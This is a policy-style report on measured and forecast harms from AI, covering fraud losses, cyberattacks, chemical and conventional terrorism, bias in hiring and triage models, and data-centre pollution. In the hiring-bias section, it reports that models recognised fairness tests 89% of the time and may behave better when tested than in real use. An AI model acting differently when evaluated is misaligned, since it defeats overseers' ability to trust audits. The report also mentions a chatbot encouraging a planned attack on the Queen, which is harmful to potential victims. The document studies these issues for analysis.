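People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion of this, or 85%, to fraud. IC3's list of the costliest crimes begins with investment scams ($8.6 billion) and business email compromise ($3 billion), in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is not in the top ten, though reported ransomware losses may leave out much of the cost, such as a factory standing idle for a week.

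Very little of the total reported loss can be attributed to AI. In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, and recorded 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Criminals used AI to clone voices and to make fake identity documents, social media profiles, and videos of public figures or relatives.

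The true share is probably higher, because victims who didn't realise a voice was artificial cannot report it. But a swindler who used a cloned voice might also have succeeded with an ordinary phone call. The $893 million therefore depends on how often victims noticed AI, and a regulator cannot use it to work out how much AI helped the swindlers.

The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports about 453,000 fraud complaints, which makes the average for all fraud about $39,000. These figures show no sign that AI lets swindlers take more from each victim. If AI is adding to the losses, it is probably by helping swindlers reach or convince more people. The comparison is rough, since the mix of scams may differ and the general group will include some victims of AI-assisted fraud.

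For a view of the future, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts in May and June 2026 what losses people would report to the FBI under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
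|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid AI progress would add an estimated $24 billion a year to losses by 2031, an increase of about half over the slow scenario. The effect of AI as a whole would be larger, because criminals have AI in the slow scenario too. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid. Many expected deception to be a main cause, through fake videos, automated targeting and messages written for each victim.

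These forecasts are less alarming than they look, because the experts expected growth in losses to slow even if AI advanced quickly. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year. The rapid scenario implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, and the slow one about 14%. The experts may be right if banks and software companies improve their defences, but they answered before any model had beaten the harder network.

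### When cyberattacks kill

Most cybercrime costs people money, but an attack can kill when it stops a system that someone's life depends on and nobody can replace that system in time.

The clearest cases of cyberattacks linked to deaths come from hospitals. In September 2020 ransomware forced University Hospital Düsseldorf to turn away emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. German prosecutors investigated but could not establish that the delay had caused her death. In June 2024 criminals launched a cyberattack on a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital's managers later confirmed that a long wait for a test result was one factor in a patient's death.

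Single cases like these are hard to interpret because the patients were already ill. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, looked for a pattern in the records of Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The number for all patients would be higher, but still far lower than the number of deaths the worst biological attacks might cause.

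Cyberattacks on power supplies have so far done less harm to people than one might expect. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers switched it back on by hand within hours, and there were no known deaths.

In each case, people had alternatives. Nurses can write on paper, another hospital can take an ambulance, and an engineer can drive to a substation. A much deadlier attack would have to overwhelm these alternatives, such as by hitting many hospitals at once or cutting off power for days in winter. If one of a city's ten hospitals closes, the other nine each need to take about 11% more patients, but if five close, the remaining five have to take twice as many. AI makes an attack on many hospitals at once more plausible, since single operators have already used it to attack dozens of organisations in parallel.

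The WannaCry attack of 2017 is some evidence against this fear. This malicious software spread by itself across the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Researchers who later examined the hospitals' records found no rise in deaths. However, a security specialist found a way to halt the software on the first day, and nobody can count on that happening again.

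All of these attacks took place before AI agents could run one, so they show what cyberattacks can do without AI. Officials expect AI to bring more attacks, including some on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would directly cause an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The forecast therefore covers both misuse and malfunction, and an event could qualify through financial damage alone.

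### AI-assisted repair

Defenders are already using AI on a large scale to find and fix flaws in their own software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October 2026.

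On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. For months before that, defenders had seemed to be keeping up. In September and again in early November, experts had not seen attacks increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

These reports do not necessarily conflict. Criminals who were already attacking companies may have started using AI, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. The total may also have been only beginning to rise. Officials have not published counts that would show whether either explanation is right.

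According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made their work faster and cheaper, and made them more persistent, largely because they could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

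If attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses, defenders will not stop them by finding new ones. A software company can write a fix in a day, but the fix protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it. Many organisations delay updates that might interrupt their work, or own old equipment that nobody updates any more. Attackers can also learn where the flaw is from a published fix, so an organisation that waits may be in more danger than before. Whether finding new weaknesses helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on how fast ordinary organisations install fixes.

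Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers in how they use AI. If an attacker's AI agent makes a mistake, the attack may fail and he can try again, but a hospital's agent that mistakes a doctor for an intruder could lock her out of her patients' records. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace.

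AI-assisted repair of software flaws is still the most encouraging development for defenders in 2026. A single fix can protect millions of computers, including many whose owners have no security staff but accept automatic updates. Such fixes do much less against fraud, which causes most of the reported losses. A scammer posing as a grandson can persuade a grandmother to send money from a phone with no known flaws.

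## Judging the chemical and conventional-weapons threats

Chemical weapons, unlike cyberattacks and fraud, involve a lot of physical work. Somebody has to make the poison, store it and carry it to the victims. AI can already help with the design, as an experiment from 2022 showed. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how people could misuse its technology. Its software normally marks down molecules that are likely to be poisonous, but for the talk the researchers made it favour them.

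In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted would be toxic. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), these included a known chemical weapon so lethal that a few grains can kill, and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. The researchers did not synthesize any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software toward toxic molecules, but not whether the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted.

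The second point matters less than it seems to, because even if 99% of the predictions were wrong, 400 deadly molecules would remain, more than any attacker could use. But the software adds little to the risk from terrorists. Armies developed lethal chemical weapons generations ago, and a terrorist who can make and deliver one of those gains little from a new one. A state might gain more, because a molecule that nobody has made before may not be on any list of controlled chemicals. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also raises this possibility.

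The experiment is also weak evidence about what beginners could do, since the people who ran it had spent decades using computers in drug research. They worried that many companies make chemicals to order with few checks. Such a company could make the designed chemical for a customer, so the danger of a design depends partly on controls over suppliers and ingredients.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

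Public trials of how much AI helps attackers have concentrated on biology, so the best evidence on chemical weapons is historical. Few groups have tried harder to make them than Aum Shinrikyo. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The cult had between 20,000 and 40,000 members worldwide and was good at recruiting scientists and engineers. It had a toxin laboratory by 1990 and later built a factory meant to produce a chemical weapon in nearly battlefield quantities.

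Its two best-known chemical attacks killed about 21 people. The first, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killed 8 and injured about 660. The second, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13, and 6,226 people reported injuries, according to police figures cited in a ten-year study of the survivors' health. Published tolls for Tokyo differ, partly because some victims died later. A year after the attack, Tucker counted 11 deaths in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. Olson counted 12 in 1999, and counts of 14 include a woman who died in 2020. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh, with one main accomplice and very little money, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

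The cult's factory was out of use at the time of the Tokyo attack because of an accident the previous summer. Most of the cult's scientists were young and inexperienced, and in the autumn of 1994 it had failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers. When its leaders learned that the police were planning raids, they attacked first, without waiting for the factory to reopen.

A current AI model might have done some of what the cult wanted from the Russians, which is a good reason to take AI's help with chemical weapons seriously. But expert advice would not have solved the cult's other problems. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame unchecked fantastical thinking, the constraints of the cult's ideology, and a capricious leadership. A leader who overrules his engineers on a whim can also ignore an AI model's advice.

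Some members also lost their nerve. Shortly before the subway attack, a planned release of a biological toxin failed because the man responsible left out the toxin. A group that relied on AI for its expertise could be smaller, with fewer members who might back out.

Chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to make than biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel for the work, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. If so, the need for hands-on skill is less of a barrier to making chemical weapons, and written advice might help an attacker more. But trained chemists are also the people who least need a chatbot to explain the recipe.

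Other groups have done no better than Aum. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) write in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious ability to use such weapons. Tin and colleagues found 434 events worldwide from 1990 to 2020 in which ideologically motivated groups or individuals used, planned to use or threatened to use chemical weapons. These events killed 965 people, or about two per event, though the average for actual attacks must be higher because the total includes plots and threats that hurt nobody. The 123 biological events in the same database killed 19 people.

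### Why a chemical attack cannot grow by itself

Past chemical attacks have killed about 50 times as many people as biological ones. Most official lists still rank biological threats first because a contagious disease can spread by itself, whereas an attacker using a chemical has to make and deliver more of it for each additional victim.

If a certain amount of a chemical agent kills ten people, an attacker needs about 100 times as much to kill 1,000, and probably more, because some of the chemical released never reaches anyone. The attacker also has to make, store and move the larger amount without having an accident or attracting police attention.

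This limits what AI can add. If AI doubles a chemical attacker's chance of success, it doubles the expected deaths from his attempt, but his supplies still set the worst case. To raise the worst case, AI would have to help him produce much more of the chemical. Aum's factory shows that a rich group can try this, and if it had worked as designed, the cult's attacks could have been far deadlier. But a factory is large and expensive, and workers, neighbours and suppliers may notice it.

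### The case for equal attention to guns and bombs

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that this discussion concentrates on the wrong weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, he notes that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. AI companies have hired specialists in CBRN weapons and repeatedly mention these weapons in their risk reports, but have done much less about conventional ones. He wants the companies to treat both as similarly important.

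The figures on past attacks support him. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, another American think tank, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* reports that chemical, biological and radiological weapons made up 0.2% of attacks between 1970 and 2019. The 965 deaths from chemical weapons between 1990 and 2020 average about 31 a year.

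Brobst's second argument is that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that better information can remedy both. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14, with the attacks in Paris that year, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

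These pairs show how much deadlier a competent attack can be, but they don't show that information made the difference. McVeigh had been a soldier. The Paris attackers had the Islamic State's backing, including money, weapons and men who had fought in Syria. A chatbot can explain how to plan an attack by several teams, but the planner would still have to find people to carry it out.

The Islamic State's history is better evidence that skill limits conventional attacks. Its members learned to build increasingly lethal vehicle bombs through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. According to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the bombs got worse and killed fewer people towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. An AI model that preserved some of the engineers' knowledge might have slowed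 this decline, although much of what they knew was tacit.

Byman and Subrahmanian agree that many attacks fail because the attackers are inexperienced and bad at logistics, but they doubt that AI can do much about it. Attackers also fail because they panic or neglect secrecy, and complex attacks require money, organisation and people who trust each other. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the incompetence comes from a lack of information.

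Even a modest share of failures caused by missing information would matter. Suppose that 50 of every 100 attacks fail, 20 for lack of information and 30 for other reasons. If AI prevents half of the failures from lack of information, successful attacks rise from 50 to 60, an increase of a fifth. Byman and Subrahmanian could call this a modest gain in competence and Brobst could call it a serious danger, and both descriptions would be fair.

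### What investigators have established

A few violent people are known to have consulted AI. The public record is incomplete, because authorities never discuss many of the plots they foil, as Broekaert and Clarke point out.

| Case | AI's reported part | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January 2025 | Law enforcement described it as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device | Breaking Defense |
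| Arrest of an 18-year-old in Vienna, April 2025 | Investigators found chats containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot | Broekaert and Clarke |
| Bombing in Delhi, November 2025 | Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon | CSIS |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | The attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand, and OpenAI had flagged the chats | Breaking Defense; Broekaert and Clarke |
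| Boko Haram, an extremist group based in Nigeria | A study found that the group used AI in planning attacks, solving problems with weapons and designing explosive devices | Breaking Defense |

None of these accounts shows that an attack would have failed, or killed fewer people, without AI. The Las Vegas bomber was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably knew more about explosives than most people who might ask a chatbot, and he was the only person who died. The Delhi allegation involves YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and beginners in the virus laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any AI model. The finding about Boko Haram may be the most important of the five, because an organised group that already attacks often can turn a small improvement into many deaths. But it describes what the group used AI for and doesn't measure how much deadlier the group became.

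AI can also affect a person's willingness to attack. On Christmas Day 2021, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. His weapon required no expert advice. If the chatbot contributed anything, it was encouragement, which safeguards that block technical instructions would not have prevented.

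The Canadian case raises the opposite possibility, that a chatbot might help prevent an attack. A person who tells a company's chatbot about a violent plan leaves a record that the company can check. Broekaert and Clarke fault OpenAI for failing to act appropriately on the chats it had flagged. This protection works only if the attacker uses a closed model. In April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters recommending models that run on a person's own computer, because no company could then report their questions to the police.

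### Propaganda first

Terrorist groups are known to use AI mostly for propaganda. Supporters of the Islamic State began experimenting with AI-generated images around 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an artificial presenter. This started an argument among supporters over whether their religion allowed such tools, and in later videos they blurred the presenter's face.

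In June 2025 a magazine published by the Islamic State's Afghan branch called AI use a religious duty for every believer, then retracted the claim. Its suggestions for using chatbots included ideas for a modest fashion business, but it did not discuss using AI to carry out attacks. Islamic State supporters usually try a technology before the group officially approves it, so this omission is only partly reassuring. Broekaert and Clarke saw supporters on private forums asking chatbots about explosives, but could not tell whether anyone had made anything.

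Glazzard and colleagues think such experiments will change little. Terrorists have often been early to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but they prefer cheap, simple and reliable weapons for attacks. While presidents and prime ministers warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, terrorists themselves turned to knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

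Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely studied how AI helps terrorists to research targets, which leaves an important gap in the sceptics' evidence. In a review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one considered what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and only in passing. With so little research, the lack of evidence that AI helps attackers is only weak support for the sceptics' view.

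Terrorists' preference for simple weapons is also less reassuring as AI becomes easier to use. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, together with better robots and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups carry out targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. Drones are the most likely route, since the Islamic State has used them for years and they are improving quickly because of the war in Ukraine. A self-steering drone could replace a skilled pilot, much as an automated laboratory could replace a skilled biologist. There are signs that al-Qaeda's affiliate in Africa's Sahel region already uses AI to modify its drones, but Broekaert and Clarke consider the evidence insufficient.

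### Probability against magnitude

Governments have neglected likely attacks to prepare for spectacular ones before. After Aum's attack in Tokyo, American officials came to expect that future terrorism would be chemical and biological, and between 1998 and 2001 the US government spent billions of dollars protecting against such attacks. A minority of experts objected that security planning should stay centred on conventional weapons. On 11 September 2001, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people without any chemical or biological weapon. In *Globally Aum*, Reader (2012) says it would be an overstatement to claim that the reaction to Aum directly helped the hijackers, but thinks it may well have led security agencies to neglect conventional attacks.

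Regulators can compare the two threats by expected deaths. If conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI raises this by 10%, 500 more people die each year. For AI to add as many deaths through chemical weapons, deaths from chemical attacks would have to rise from about 31 a year to about 531, or roughly seventeenfold. A small percentage increase in deaths from a common kind of attack can therefore kill more people than a large percentage increase in deaths from a rare one. This is a strong argument for giving conventional weapons at least as much attention as chemical ones, unless AI makes it much easier to produce chemical weapons in quantity.

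The comparison with biological weapons is closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts imply at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year once AI matches a top team of virologists, though that figure is very uncertain. The 10% for conventional attacks is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true effect. But a regulator could estimate that effect sooner than the biological one, because conventional attacks happen often enough for investigators to record how many attackers used AI and whether their attacks were deadlier than the rest.

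## Measuring bias and environmental harm

AI can cause bias and pollution without an attacker, so a regulator does not have to guess how many people would try to cause them. The regulator still needs to know how often the harm occurs, how bad it is each time, and how much of it would have happened without AI. The last of these is often the hardest to determine, because human managers also discriminate and data centres ran on coal power before chatbots existed.

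### How a system comes to treat groups differently

A hiring tool that learns from biased decisions can reproduce their bias even if nobody programs it to discriminate. Hiding each applicant's sex may not help, because the tool can use a proxy, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as a feature that correlates with something else. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about ethnicity.

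Designers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an American health-care algorithm that affected millions of patients and used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

Even a careful designer has to choose between definitions of fairness. Suppose that 50 of 100 families in one district have made mistakes in their benefit claims, and 20 of 100 in another. In both districts, a tool flags 80% of the families who made a mistake, and 80% of the families it flags have made one. By those two measures it treats the districts equally, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 families with correct claims in the first district (20%) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). A family with a correct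 claim is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation in the first district. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that, outside a few special cases, no tool can make all three rates equal across groups when the underlying rates of mistakes differ.

### Hiring

Researchers usually test for bias by changing a person's apparent identity and nothing else. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 AI models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

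GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is slightly worse than human recruiters at 108 large American companies, who favoured white names by 1.6 points in an earlier experiment. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Bias in either direction is unfair, and a regulator who relied on an audit from 2023 would now be looking for bias against the wrong groups.

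The most recent models may have smaller gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on job applications, credit files and emergency patients, again varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured.

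The researchers also asked the models what an obvious bias test had been for, and the models identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time. Models may behave better in tests they recognise than in real use, a problem that also affects tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers therefore hid some comparisons among applications of varying quality, and still found no significant gap. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and emergency care data were not.

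In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked them to estimate a salary while playing either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received average estimates 1% to 2.8% higher. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

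These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. An AI model could select more women for interviews and still recommend lower pay for them, and an employer who checked only the interview selections would conclude that women had the advantage.

### Health care

Young and Matthews studied triage, in which emergency staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. They took records from a Boston hospital, changed each patient's sex and first name, and had five AI models rate the urgency of both versions. Across 374,275 ratings, the change altered the urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

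An altered rating is not necessarily bias, because the changes may favour men as often as women. But two of the models favoured men. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman about twice as often as to the man, and Gemini-3-Flash gave it to the woman about a third more often than to the man. Removing the name, age and sex from the records reduced Gemini-3-Flash's rate of altered ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of accuracy.

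The same two researchers got a different result for pain treatment in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). They tested a panel of 17 models, making 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex, and found no difference that remained significant after correction. The estimates for pain severity were precise, but those for opioid prescribing were less so, and a smaller study in the same paper could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

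The models differed far more from one another. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A patient's treatment could therefore depend much more on which product the hospital bought than on the patient's race, and a regulator who looked only for discrimination would miss this.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The clearest example of severe harm comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authorities introduced a system in 2013 to score childcare-benefit claims for risk of errors and fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the system counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The state auditor and the data protection authority also found evidence of discrimination. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies,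 adds that officials illegally recorded whether Dutch citizens held a second nationality.

Officials wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, often more than a family could repay. By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to government answers in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment, and thousands were still seeking compensation for additional losses.

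The compensation process has caused further suffering. In 14,805 cases, officials first decided that a parent was not a victim, then reversed that decision after a fuller review. Courts set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them.

Some families also lost their children for a time. Authorities placed 2,090 of the victims' 68,165 children outside the home between 2015 and June 2022, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication service. The count does not show how many would have stayed with their parents without the scandal, but the unjust demands contributed heavily to many families' problems.

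The algorithm helped to select families for investigation, but it was not responsible for all of the harm, because officials made the demands and enforced them harshly. Investigators can establish that the algorithm played a part, but not how much smaller the harm would have been without it. The same is true when a bomber has consulted a chatbot.

### Losses that nobody notices

Unlike the Dutch parents, who received a letter, a rejected job applicant usually learns only that someone else got the job. If a hiring tool lowers one group's chance of an interview by two percentage points, 20 of every 1,000 applicants from that group miss an interview they would otherwise have had, and no rejected applicant can tell whether they were among the 20. Detecting the loss requires comparing thousands of decisions.

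Such losses can still add up. Suppose employers set pay by the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected. For every woman paid $60,000, an equally qualified man would receive about $600 to $1,700 more. Across a million women, the gap would total $600 million to $1.7 billion a year, which is similar to the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-related crime in 2025. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) points out that small errors can also add up in medicine. American emergency departments receive more than 150 million visits a year. If women make half of them and a triage tool underrated the urgency of one woman's case in 100, it would make that error 750,000 times a year. Most of these women would come to no harm, but a few with heart attacks might wait too long for treatment.

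Laboratory tests show how a model treats two identical applicants, but nobody publishes how many employers and hospitals use each model or how often staff overrule it. Outsiders also need access to a system to test it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, needed months of negotiations and records requests to obtain the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients. Its reporters could then show that the model systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

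### Electricity, carbon and water

Environmental harm is easier to measure because electricity use is metered. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024, and the agency expects about 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the total. Their share would rise to about 3% by 2030.

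Only part of this is due to AI, since data centres also store photographs, process payments and stream films. According to the agency, electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while all data centres together used about 70 TWh more than in 2024. If use by the other centres did not fall, AI-focused centres added at most 70 TWh, so they used no more than about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. Their true share is probably lower, because other data centres were growing too. Some AI work also runs in ordinary data centres, so this limit does not strictly apply to AI as a whole.

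An individual user usually adds very little to AI's energy use. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. Total energy consumption therefore depends on whether efficiency improves faster than people adopt these heavier uses.

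The agency expects data centres' carbon emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. AI might save energy elsewhere, for instance by making factories more efficient. Documented uses could save up to 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2035 if they spread widely, but data centres are already using power.

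Water use is less well documented. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that generating their electricity consumed roughly 800 billion more. These figures again cover all data centres. National totals are also a poor measure of the harm, because a litre matters much more in a town facing drought than beside a large river.

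### Deaths from air pollution

Power stations that burn coal or gas release fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. In *Health-Informed Computing* (2024, first titled *The Unpaid Toll* and since revised), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated how many people die because of the electricity that American data centres use. They worked out what share of each region's power went to data centres and attributed the same share of the power stations' pollution to those data centres. They added pollution from the data centres' diesel backup generators, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model to estimate where the pollution would travel and how many people it would harm.

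| Year and scenario | Deaths | Health cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, high growth | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

Each figure could plausibly be about a quarter higher or lower. The 2023 cost was about 1.3% of the health cost of all fuel that Americans burned in power stations, factories and buildings. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, whose coal-fired power stations supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

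These deaths are model estimates and can't be traced to individual people. The EPA's model assumes the pollution rules that applied in May 2018, so later changes in regulation could make the estimates too high or too low. Han and colleagues also left out pollution from making chips and servers, which lowers the total. Their method assigns data centres an average share of existing pollution. The pollution that new data centres add could be worse than average if they keep an old coal plant open, or much less if they run on new solar power.

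The estimates do not separate AI from other computing either. If all the growth since 2023 were due to AI, AI would cause roughly 270 to 830 American deaths in 2028, plus its share of the 433 deaths that data centres caused in 2023.

Some pollution comes from AI alone. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that turbines at a single site created a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. In July 2026 Reuters reported that pollution from an unpermitted power project by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, hit Black communities hardest, which makes the environmental harm a form of unequal treatment as well.

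Much of the damage may be cheap to prevent. Han and colleagues simulated one technology company that could move computing between its American sites, each of which could use up to one and a half times its normal electricity. Sending work to places where pollution harmed fewer people cut the health cost by about a quarter and slightly reduced the electricity bill. Choosing sites only for low carbon emissions did not have this effect, because low carbon emissions do not always mean clean air.

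### Laws that already apply

Discrimination law applies to a biased decision whether or not a computer made it, and courts are now deciding whether the company that sold the software is also responsible. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, is suing Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of job seekers aged 40 or over nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had backed him.

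In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she rejected Workday's argument that the law does not cover applicants outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, but the ruling suggests that one state's law can affect hiring outside that state.

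Other rules require checks before anyone sues. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their makers must assess and monitor them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. European equality and data protection law applies in the meantime.

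| Harm | Main rules | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Discrimination law, New York's audit rule, the EU AI Act | Courts, employment and civil rights agencies, national authorities in the EU |
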